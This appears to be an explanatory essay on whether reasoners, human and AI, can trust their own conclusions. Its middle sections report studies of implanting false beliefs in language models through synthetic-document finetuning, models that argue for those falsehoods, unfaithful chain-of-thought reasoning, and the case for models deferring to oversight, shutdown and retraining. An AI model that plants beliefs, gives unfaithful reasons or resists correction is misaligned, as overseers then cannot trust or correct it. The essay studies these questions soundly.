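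*Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises a similar possibility for estimators that make best guesses from arguments that fall short of proof, and revise those guesses when new arguments arrive. Such an estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a good argument for a conclusion exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but nobody has yet built a general estimator of this kind.

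### Does trust need a proof?

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would rather not modify the other agent when given the chance. They study agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning their present situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

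One of their theorems assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. They are unhappy with this theorem because the agent then trusts itself only through "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their improved theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will choose. But the agent must estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes to weaken this assumption by letting the estimate fall short, as long as the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

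In online discussions, some people deny that the Löbian obstacle is a problem. They argue that people use logic every day without proving it sound, and that an artificial agent could do the same. It would believe that its logic was sound without having that belief as an axiom, and would accept another agent's proof for the same reason that it accepts its own. Their opponents reply that if the agent uses this belief to approve successors, it is reasoning with a stronger system than before, and can trust successors that use the old system but not ones that share its new belief. If the belief has no effect on its decisions, the agent still will not build its successor.

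The opponents are right about agents that act only on proof, because reinterpreting Löb's theorem does not change what such an agent can derive. But the sceptics have a good case against building agents that way. Deep Blue's programmers would never have switched it on if they had insisted on a proof. Similarly, a mathematician who relies on her reasoning by default, as Burge and Wright allow, does not need to prove it sound first.

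A designer might also avoid the obstacle by leaving part of the agent fixed. A commenter on *seeking collaborators* thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself until it is superintelligent, but would be more excited by research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the rest become very powerful. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, wants self-rewriting programs to accept only changes that come with proofs. This works well as long as the proof checker stays the same. If a change can replace the checker, someone has to decide whether to trust the new checker on proofs that do not exist yet, and the obstacle returns.

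A *Gödel machine* is a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total risk of error across all the tests the program will ever run. With a limit of 5 per cent, the program could allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first test, 1.25 per cent on the second, and so on, halving the risk each time. These risks never add up to more than 5 per cent, so the chance that the program *ever* accepts a change that is no improvement stays within that limit. Hume's endless doubts need not destroy all confidence for the same reason. However, the tests measure improvement only against a chosen objective, so if the program's makers chose a faulty one, its changes could pass every test and still make it worse.

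## What experiments show about artificial reasoners

A *language model* is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers can more or less examine one from outside and ask its maker how it was built, which Descartes could not do with his own mind. They know which company made it and roughly how. They can also plant an error in one copy, leave another alone and count how often each goes wrong. They can therefore test on real systems some of the claims that philosophers have tested on imagined diners and drugged volunteers.

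### Where the doubt arises in a language model

One of the two places where a language model keeps conclusions is its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They supply most of what the model can say about the world. It can immediately say what a triangle's angles add up to, for example, without a proof or the textbooks it learned from in front of it. Weights can hold long texts as well as single facts. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user got Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, to recite a long account of its own values. The text was not in the model's instructions, but Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training.

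The second place is the *context*, the text a model can read while it works, which includes the user's question and the model's own earlier answers. This text is kept word for word, but a model can read only a limited amount at once, so on a long task the software that runs the model may replace older text with a summary. If the summary keeps "Lemma proved" but leaves out the proof, the model can no longer inspect the proof.

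The other half of Descartes' doubt applies to a model even without a demon, because the company that chooses the texts and rewards that shape the model can make mistakes with either or install a falsehood on purpose. Of the three reasoners with different makers, a model most resembles Ann, whose maker was competent and honest, but a model's maker sometimes plants errors in copies of it to study the effects.

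A model has two advantages over Descartes' student. It can reread the steps of a proof word for word while they remain in its context. Outsiders can also study its training and ask it the same question a thousand times without showing it its earlier attempts. The mathematician who rechecked her own proof could not make such independent attempts. But the model uses the same weights each time, so independent attempts do not correct a fault in the weights.

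It is debatable whether a model believes anything. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could look up. When researchers say that a model believes a claim, they usually mean that it consistently behaves as if the claim were true. The experiments below require belief only in this sense.

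### Planting a false belief

In 2025 Rowan Wang and colleagues described a way to give a model an *implanted belief*, a false claim that developers have trained it to treat as true. Another model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The developers then continue training the first model on these documents, which researchers call *finetuning*. One legitimate reason to do this is to corrupt a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

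Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Some were plausible claims about recent events, and others were claims that contradicted basic science, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). For each falsehood, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true and used that description to generate 40,000 documents. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the falsehood unprompted.

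For comparison, the researchers also tried editing particular weights and stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. The weight edits worked badly throughout. Instructions and finetuning both led the model to use most of the falsehoods in tasks that never mentioned them. For example, if the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers might ask it to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

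When challenged, the model often gave up false beliefs that came from instructions, but it mostly kept those that came from finetuning, except for some of the most absurd. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave it a passage that assumed the falsehood and asked what was wrong with the passage. In a third, a different model spent four turns of conversation pointing out contradictions, and the finetuned models often tried to convince it of the falsehood.

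The warning about finetuning is higher-order evidence, much like the news that Christensen's volunteer had drunk a drug that impairs people's logic. It gives the model some reason to suspect its own beliefs about cakes. Yet the warning weakened the implanted beliefs only slightly. This shows that a warning may fail to correct the reasoner who needs it, because a maker who can install a belief can also make it resistant to warnings. The result doesn't count against the view that a reasoner should discount for its own errors, since that view concerns what a reasoner *ought* to do.

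### Thinking for longer

Descartes recommended going over a deduction repeatedly. Slocum and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-32B, a *reasoning model*, which is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They implanted six falsehoods in the model, told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions, and varied how long it thought. In one version they had it work through 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, and in another they had it imagine thinking for anything from five seconds to a full working day.

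None of the methods consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one case the model considered the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. The model rarely revised a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. These results match what the planted-fault calculation predicts, and they count against rehearsal as a remedy.

Slocum and colleagues tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), because beyond that the model just repeated itself. A model that can reason usefully for much longer might do better. They also suspect that developers did not reward reasoning models for criticising deeply held beliefs, and a developer could change that. But they found some evidence that the technique works better on larger models and still works on models that know about it.

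A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), supports the contrast between instructions and training. It describes a model trained to treat whatever appears in a marked part of its instructions as true. This instilled false beliefs better than ordinary instructions did, but the beliefs gave way more easily over several turns of argument than those other models had acquired from 10,000 documents each. A model may therefore find it harder to correct false conclusions it remembers from training than those it is reading in its context, which is roughly what Descartes feared.

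### Does the falsehood leave a trace?

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a *probe*, a simple statistical test that uses this activity to classify a statement as true or false. They trained it on 200 statements from ordinary quiz questions. It then classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Only the most absurd falsehoods tended to be classified as false.

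They then made the test harder to pass. They implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a new probe on the right answers for 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied partly on this quirk, so its success need not mean that the model doubts the falsehoods.

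These results favour philosophers who hold that knowledge depends on having been well made. A finetuned copy and an untouched copy can each give a confident answer about the temperature of an oven, and their internal activity may even mark both answers as true in the same way, but only the untouched copy's answer came from a process that tends towards the truth. The stricter probe weakens this support a little, because it could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. However, its designers had to supply labels showing which of the other claims were false. Slocum and colleagues still worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the technique might learn to use such differences itself.

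### Errors carried forward

A model also relies on conclusions it reached earlier in the same task. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps without an error. That is about 69 steps if *p* is 0.99, and about ten times as many at the mathematician's 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. They then show that real models break its assumptions.

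The task needed almost no intelligence. The researchers gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best one in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have reached that point until about turn 69.

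The models made errors more often as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen number of mistakes, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse than at the start even when the record was perfect, presumably because it was long. Larger models mostly avoided this drop. But the more mistakes the record contained, the worse the models did, including very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The score at each turn depended only on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so these were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

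This is awkward for the idea that memory only preserves conclusions for later use. The record kept every earlier answer perfectly, but it also influenced the model's later steps. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. Burge could reply that his claim concerns what supports a belief, not what influences the next step. That seems right in principle, but in practice a reasoner that finds mistakes in its earlier work has a reason to distrust its present step too, which favours discounting.

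Reasoning models behaved differently. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that could write out their reasoning at each turn. Like the student on Friday, the models could see their earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers. The models may have avoided the old mistakes by working independently of what they remembered, so the result gives little reason to trust memory, which anyone must rely on to get far in mathematics.

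The task is artificial, though Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in more realistic tests of agents. They compared leading models by measuring how many additions each could do in one turn and still be right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Those models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The finding about non-reasoning models may also matter less as developers turn to models that reason before they answer.

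### Catching the mistake in someone else's work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models judge their own work as strictly as other people's. Tsui put a wrong statement, such as that one plus one is three, either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and kept everything else the same. A model that corrected the mistake in the user's message but not in its own answer clearly had the knowledge to spot it but did not use that knowledge.

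He measured the gap as a *blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering the right answer drops when the error is its own rather than a user's. If it recovers 80 per cent of the time from a user's error and 20 per cent of the time from its own, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 openly available models that do not reason before answering, and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The errors came from very easy questions, school mathematics problems and real mistakes in model-written solutions.

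Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui thinks training causes the blind spot, because developers train ordinary models on example answers that almost never show anyone correcting their own mistake. When he trained one small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot fell by 76 per cent. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small or negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors slightly more often than a user's.

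This supports Hume's demand that a reasoner check each new judgement against its record of mistakes. The models treated their own statements as more reliable than the same words from a user, although nothing about the evidence justified the difference. A defender of entitlement could say that trusting oneself by default is still reasonable as long as one stops when a mistake is in plain view, but the non-reasoning models often failed to stop.

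The 64.5 per cent figure describes mistakes that Tsui inserted, so it does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. He also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if a user had made them. The models now caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of these mistakes, which they could have caught all along. The others may have been beyond their knowledge, in which case attributing them to a user would not help.

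Slocum and colleagues asked models finetuned to believe a falsehood to criticise a passage that stated it. This is close to Tsui's trick, because it presents the falsehood as somebody else's writing, but the models still usually missed it. The absurd falsehoods were an exception. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could recognise that law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. A reasoner can thus go wrong because it fails to use what it knows, or because its maker has changed what it treats as known, and a fresh look at its own work helps only with the first problem.

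### The reasons a model gives

If a model writes out its reasoning, a user might expect to learn why it reached its answer. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if its steps are the ones that produced the answer. They usually have to test faithfulness indirectly. Suppose someone asks a model whether river A is longer than river B, and in a separate conversation whether B is longer than A. If the model answers yes both times and gives different grounds for each answer, those grounds probably do not explain its answers.

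Earlier researchers often planted a misleading hint in the question and checked whether the model reported using it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary test questions, without planted hints, and still finds unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

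*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other tests. In one, researchers cut short, reworded or added mistakes to the chains of thought of Claude models. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is added, its reasoning may have had little effect on the answer. In another, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Those three models are no longer recent, and faithfulness varies with the task and the model, so these results may not hold for current systems.

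Unfaithful reasoning reduces one of a model's supposed advantages over Descartes' student, the ability to reread its steps. The student at least remembered correctly that she had found the proof convincing. A model that rereads its chain of thought may find a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way, and wrongly treat the conclusion as having been based on that argument.

This matters much less for proofs, because a valid proof establishes its theorem whatever caused the model to write it down. Frise distinguishes having good reasons from believing something *because* of them, and an unfaithful but valid proof still gives the model a good reason, even if the proof isn't why the model believes the theorem. It matters more when the written steps cannot settle the question, as when a model explains why it judged one job applicant better than another.

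### Noticing an intrusion

A model might still be able to notice directly that something has interfered with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested this by finding a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to the model's activity while it was working. He had told the model he might do this, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an "injected thought" and named the concept correctly. Some other models did so less often.

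*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test in which the researchers tell the model that they will inject a thought in half the trials. Without the other half, a model that always claimed to notice an injected thought would seem able to detect them. A second model judges separately whether the first detected an injected thought and whether it named the right concept.

Lindsey's result is some evidence that models don't invent everything they report about themselves. But he warns that some of what the model says may be embellished. For example, when Claude Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as standing out unnaturally, it may only have been following the suggestion in the question.

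If a model detects faults in its own thinking only some of the time, its failure to detect any is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose it notices half of all injected thoughts and never raises a false alarm. If the chance that a thought was injected starts at a half and the model notices nothing, that chance falls only to a third. Wright could still call the model entitled to trust itself.

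The thoughts Lindsey injected were also temporary. A model might notice one because it disturbs the model's normal activity, whereas a belief implanted in the weights is part of that normal activity. Noticing an injected thought would therefore not show that a model could notice a fault planted in its weights.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic has told its models that it may have made them badly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have. The document is addressed mainly to Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It says that training is imperfect, and that current models may have acquired mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". It also says that Claude should consider that its own reasoning may be corrupt, whether through bad training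 or tampering.

They ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". If the people responsible for a model try to stop or retrain it, it may object openly but should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. They also warn that a series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. They prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue, rather than take drastic action by itself, when it thinks it should depart from what its users want.

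Claude may still keep its conclusions. It may explore and discuss an unusual argument, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent. Descartes applied his doubt to what he accepted as knowledge and kept it out of practical life. Askell and colleagues do nearly the reverse by leaving Claude free to reason and applying the doubt to its actions. They have a good reason, because many copies of a model may act on the same mistake at once, while Descartes' student uses her theorem to build only one roof.

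Anthropic also explains that it ranks this kind of safety above ethics because current models may have mistaken beliefs, flawed values or too little understanding of their situation, not because safety matters more in the end.

### The case for deferring

Askell and colleagues compare four cases. If a model has good values and accepts oversight, people lose very little. If it has bad values and accepts oversight, people can prevent a disaster. A model with good values that resists oversight may do no harm, but only because its makers were lucky. If a model has bad values and resists oversight, the result could be catastrophic.

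The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the model's values are seriously flawed, *L* the loss that oversight would prevent if they are, and *c* the cost of deferring if they are not. Deferring is better on average when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

If, for example, *L* is a thousand times *c*, the model should defer as long as *q* is more than about one in a thousand. This is why the argument can work for a reasoner in deep uncertainty. Cass could not defend any particular probability that her maker had built her badly, but she could still follow the argument if she thought the chance was not tiny. This applies the discounting view to actions, with a larger discount where a mistake would do more harm.

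The inequality assumes that the overseers will use their control well, and Askell and colleagues accept that they might not. They say a model that always submits is dangerous because its good behaviour would depend entirely on the people in charge. They therefore want Claude to lean towards accepting correction without always submitting. If someone steals the model's weights, or a group inside Anthropic bypasses the company's official processes, Claude no longer owes this deference to whoever controls it.

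Anthropic also does not want Claude's acceptance of oversight to depend on whether Claude finds the argument for it convincing. If training had damaged Claude's judgement, the damage might also affect how it judges that argument, so the policy is less dogmatic than it looks. Lasonen-Aarnio pointed out that a regress of rules for handling self-doubt could end only with a rule that is itself immune to doubt, and Anthropic has tried to supply one. A model's designers can reasonably choose such a rule, but their choice does not prove to the model that the rule is right.

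### The same maker

One objection is that the advice comes from the maker under suspicion. If Anthropic could accidentally give a model bad values, it could also give the model a bad disposition to defer. A dishonest company would also have good reason to teach its models to accept its corrections.

The model's agreement with the advice doesn't settle the matter either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents that discussed the values and conduct their developers intended for them. They then gave two models identical further training, and the models ended up with different values, depending on which intentions the earlier documents had described. Li and colleagues used the technique to reduce harmful behaviour by AI agents, but their result also shows that makers can shape a model's values with documents *about* those values. If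 a model that has learned from Anthropic's constitution agrees with it, this is therefore weak evidence that the constitution is right.

The objection also applies to a model that decides to trust itself. The company that trained it to defer also trained the judgement it would rely on if it refused. Reid made the same point about reason and the senses. Suspicion of the maker therefore gives a model no reason to prefer its own conclusions to the maker's corrections.

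There is also some reason to prefer human corrections when the fault in a model is accidental. Overseers can compare the model with others, examine its training and see the results of its actions. Their beliefs did not come from the faulty training, so they may recognise a mistake that the model treats as obviously true. This advantage is smaller if they share the assumptions that produced the fault, as people in one company easily might.

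The case for deferring to overseers disappears if they deliberately planted the fault in the reasoner, because deference would then help to protect it. Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, and that it hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. Claude has to rely mostly on Anthropic's own statements about this.

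## Can outside checks replace trust in the maker?

For at least some questions, a person can accept a reasoner's conclusion without trusting the reasoner or its maker. If Claude says that 91 is not prime and gives the factors 7 and 13, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer. But Claude has to take Anthropic's word for much of what it knows about Anthropic.

### Proofs on paper and other readers

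Writing a proof down removes most of the reliance on memory. On Friday the student can recheck the steps on Monday's page rather than rely on remembering that she checked them. This works even for proofs too long to rehearse until they seem like a single thought. But she still judges each step with the same mind, so a fault planted by her maker would lead her to approve the same bad step on paper as in her head.

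Other people can read the page too, and they may not have her fault. Suppose each reader has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that hides a certain mistake. If the faults are independent, the chance that three readers all have one is one in a million. If one maker gave all three the same mind, the chance is still 1 per cent, and adding readers with that mind would not reduce it. Most real cases lie somewhere between. If there is one chance in a thousand that something the readers share, such as the textbook they all learned from, gave them all the fault, then no number of readers can bring the risk below one in a thousand.

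In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions never share a colour. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. Kempe's readers were competent and had no reason to protect him, but the same faulty step convinced them too.

Copies of one language model are even less independent than Kempe's readers, because they have the same weights. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, so an error common in that text may appear in all of them.

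### Multiplying back

A check can also expose a fault without a second reasoner if it reaches the answer by a route that avoids the fault. In 1994 the engineer Tim Coe used a computer with Intel's Pentium chip to divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, then multiply the result by 3,145,727. He should have got back the number he started with, but Coe (1994) reported in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* that he got 4,195,579, which is 256 too low.

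*Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) traces the Pentium chip's division errors to five entries that Intel accidentally left out of a table. In the more precise of the two number formats the paper considers, the chip got about one in every 9 billion random divisions wrong.

The fault was accidental, but otherwise it was just like the planted faults the mathematician worried about. A user who repeated Coe's division would have got the same wrong result every time. Testing the chip in advance with a million random divisions would have had only about one chance in 9,000 of revealing the fault. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor revealed it immediately, because multiplication did not use the faulty table.

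### Checking the answer instead of the program

Computer scientists have developed this idea into a general method called *program checking*. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* credits it to Manuel Blum, who set it out with Sampath Kannan in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A *checker* is a second program that examines the first program's answer to a particular question. It has to meet two conditions:

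- If the first program answers every possible question correctly, the checker always accepts its answer.
- If the first program answers this question wrongly, the checker rejects the answer with overwhelming probability.

If a program is right on the current input but wrong on another, the definition lets the checker either accept or reject it. The checker therefore does not have to certify the whole program, which would be much harder. A user with a checker can work with a program she knows to be faulty, as long as she checks each answer before relying on it.

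The standard example is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry in the product AB comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of AB is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so the last entry is wrong.

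In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to catch such errors without redoing the multiplication. Once the program has given its answer, the user tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list r of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C really is AB, then A(Br) and Cr must be equal. With two columns there are four possible lists:

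| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no error found |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no error found |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Two of the four lists expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half of the possible lists will do so, wherever the errors lie. If C is wrong in some column, changing only the entry of r for that column from 0 to 1 adds the correct column to A(Br) and the wrong column to Cr. Since the two columns differ, A(Br) and Cr cannot be equal both before and after the change. The lists therefore come in pairs that differ only in that entry, and at least one list in each pair exposes the error.

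A wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round. If the user tosses the coins afresh each time, its chance of passing twenty rounds is at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of the test take at most 60 million. The version in UC Davis's lecture uses random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of coin tosses, so almost any choice of numbers exposes an error.

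### What the coin does for a suspicious user

The one-in-a-million figure comes from the coin tosses, so it holds whoever wrote the program and whatever they intended. A hostile maker who knew every detail of the test still could not improve his chances unless he also knew the tosses in advance. If he knew that r would be (1, 0), for example, he could put his error in the second column, where the test would miss it. The user must therefore toss the coins after she has the answer.

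Cass knows nothing about her maker, so she cannot defend any figure for the chance that it is hostile. She can work out how rarely this test will pass a wrong answer without that figure, but she needs it to work out how likely an answer that has passed is to be wrong, because that also depends on how often the program makes mistakes. If the answer had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong before the test, passing twenty rounds reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million. If it had a 99 per cent chance of being wrong, passing reduces that to about one in ten thousand. But if the program never gives a right answer, any answer that passes is wrong, though hardly any will pass.

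However often the mathematician rechecked her own work and got the same answer, her 1 per cent suspicion of a planted fault never fell. If the suspicion concerns a matrix product and she can trust her simpler arithmetic, Freivalds' test can almost eliminate it.

Blum and Wasserman's *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (1996) proposes building checkers into hardware and software to catch errors like the Pentium's as they happen.

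### Proof assistants

Few theorems have a test as simple as Freivalds', but a program called a *proof assistant* can check almost any proof if someone writes it out in enough detail. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) explains that Lean, one of the best-known proof assistants, can verify a proof almost instantly.

The user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, perhaps with help from a language model or from large, complicated programs that search for proofs. Then a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Only the kernel has to be correct. A faulty search program or language model may fail to find a proof, but if it produces a bad one, the kernel will reject it. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof came from a careful mathematician, a careless one or a machine whose maker wanted to deceive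 people.

The mathematician who finds it obvious that every statement implies its converse would quickly discover her fault if she used Lean. Her bad argument for the lemma about even squares needs a rule that lets her reverse an implication, and Lean has none. Lean's kernel would reject her proof every time, however obvious the step seemed to her, and would accept the good proof of the same lemma.

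The kernel cannot prove its own soundness, because the limits on self-proof apply to it too. Its users have other reasons to trust it: the kernel is small enough for people to read, and programmers have written separate checkers that can verify the same proofs.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems.

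OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit.

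The two dependent manuscripts used a result without rechecking its proof, as the mathematician did with her lemma on Friday. All of mathematics works this way, which lets an error spread from one paper to the next. A complete Lean proof has to include proofs of everything it uses, so every result it borrows has been checked.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries about the results that lack Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven notable, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

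He seems right, because OpenAI's confidence in a proof is much weaker evidence than a formal check. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such work is hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but OpenAI had been confident in one that turned out to be wrong.

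### Does a computer's proof give knowledge by reason alone?

A person who accepts a theorem because Lean has checked its proof may never have followed the proof. Philosophers first argued about this kind of knowledge over the four-colour theorem, which Kempe thought he had proved. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them all, which nobody could have done by hand.

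The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians can know the theorem only *a posteriori*, or by experience. In a passage quoted in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, he says our knowledge of it must be "qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". He thought that relying on a computer brings an experiment into mathematics, and that accepting the result as a theorem changes what "proof" means. Some critics reply that an argument can be a proof even if it is too long for any human to survey.

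Burge disagrees with Tymoczko about the kind of knowledge a computer can provide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he extended his account of entitlement, which covered accepting other people's word, to computer-aided proof. In his view, a mathematician needs her eyes to read what a colleague has written, but her eyesight delivers the claim to her and need not be part of what supports it. Memory plays the same role when she relies on her lemma. If a computer's output can reach her in this way too, she can know the four-colour theorem a priori without having followed its proof.

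Tymoczko's argument is hard to confine to computers. A mathematician's brain is also an instrument that sometimes goes wrong, and Hume wanted people to allow for that even in simple sums. If uncertainty about the instrument makes knowledge a posteriori, anyone who works through a long proof by hand has only a posteriori knowledge of its conclusion. Tymoczko could reply that a person who follows a proof sees why the theorem is true, which they can't learn from a computer's result alone. That is a loss, and mathematicians have made this complaint about OpenAI's manuscripts, but it concerns understanding more than certainty.

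Neither Tymoczko nor Burge offers much help to someone who doubts the computer's maker. Tymoczko has to allow for faults in the machine, and the entitlement Burge describes lapses when there is a specific reason for suspicion. Georges Gonthier gave the doubter more help in 2005, when he completed a version of the four-color theorem's proof that a proof assistant checked from beginning to end. Mathematicians then had to trust only a small kernel, which many other proofs had already tested, instead of a long special-purpose program.

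### A correct check of the wrong claim

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but that statement may differ from what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because no natural number is below zero. Someone who forgets this convention can prove a true theorem about the wrong kind of subtraction. She could also include two contradictory assumptions, and the kernel would then accept a valid proof of any statement from them.

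A dishonest maker would do better to tamper with the statement of a theorem than with its proof. He could correctly prove something slightly weaker than the theorem people wanted and hope that nobody compared the two. The organisers of Lean's public benchmark seem to recognise that statements need human judgement, since people carefully review each new problem while a computer verifies the solutions. Even when a theorem is well stated, a Lean proof does not establish that it is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

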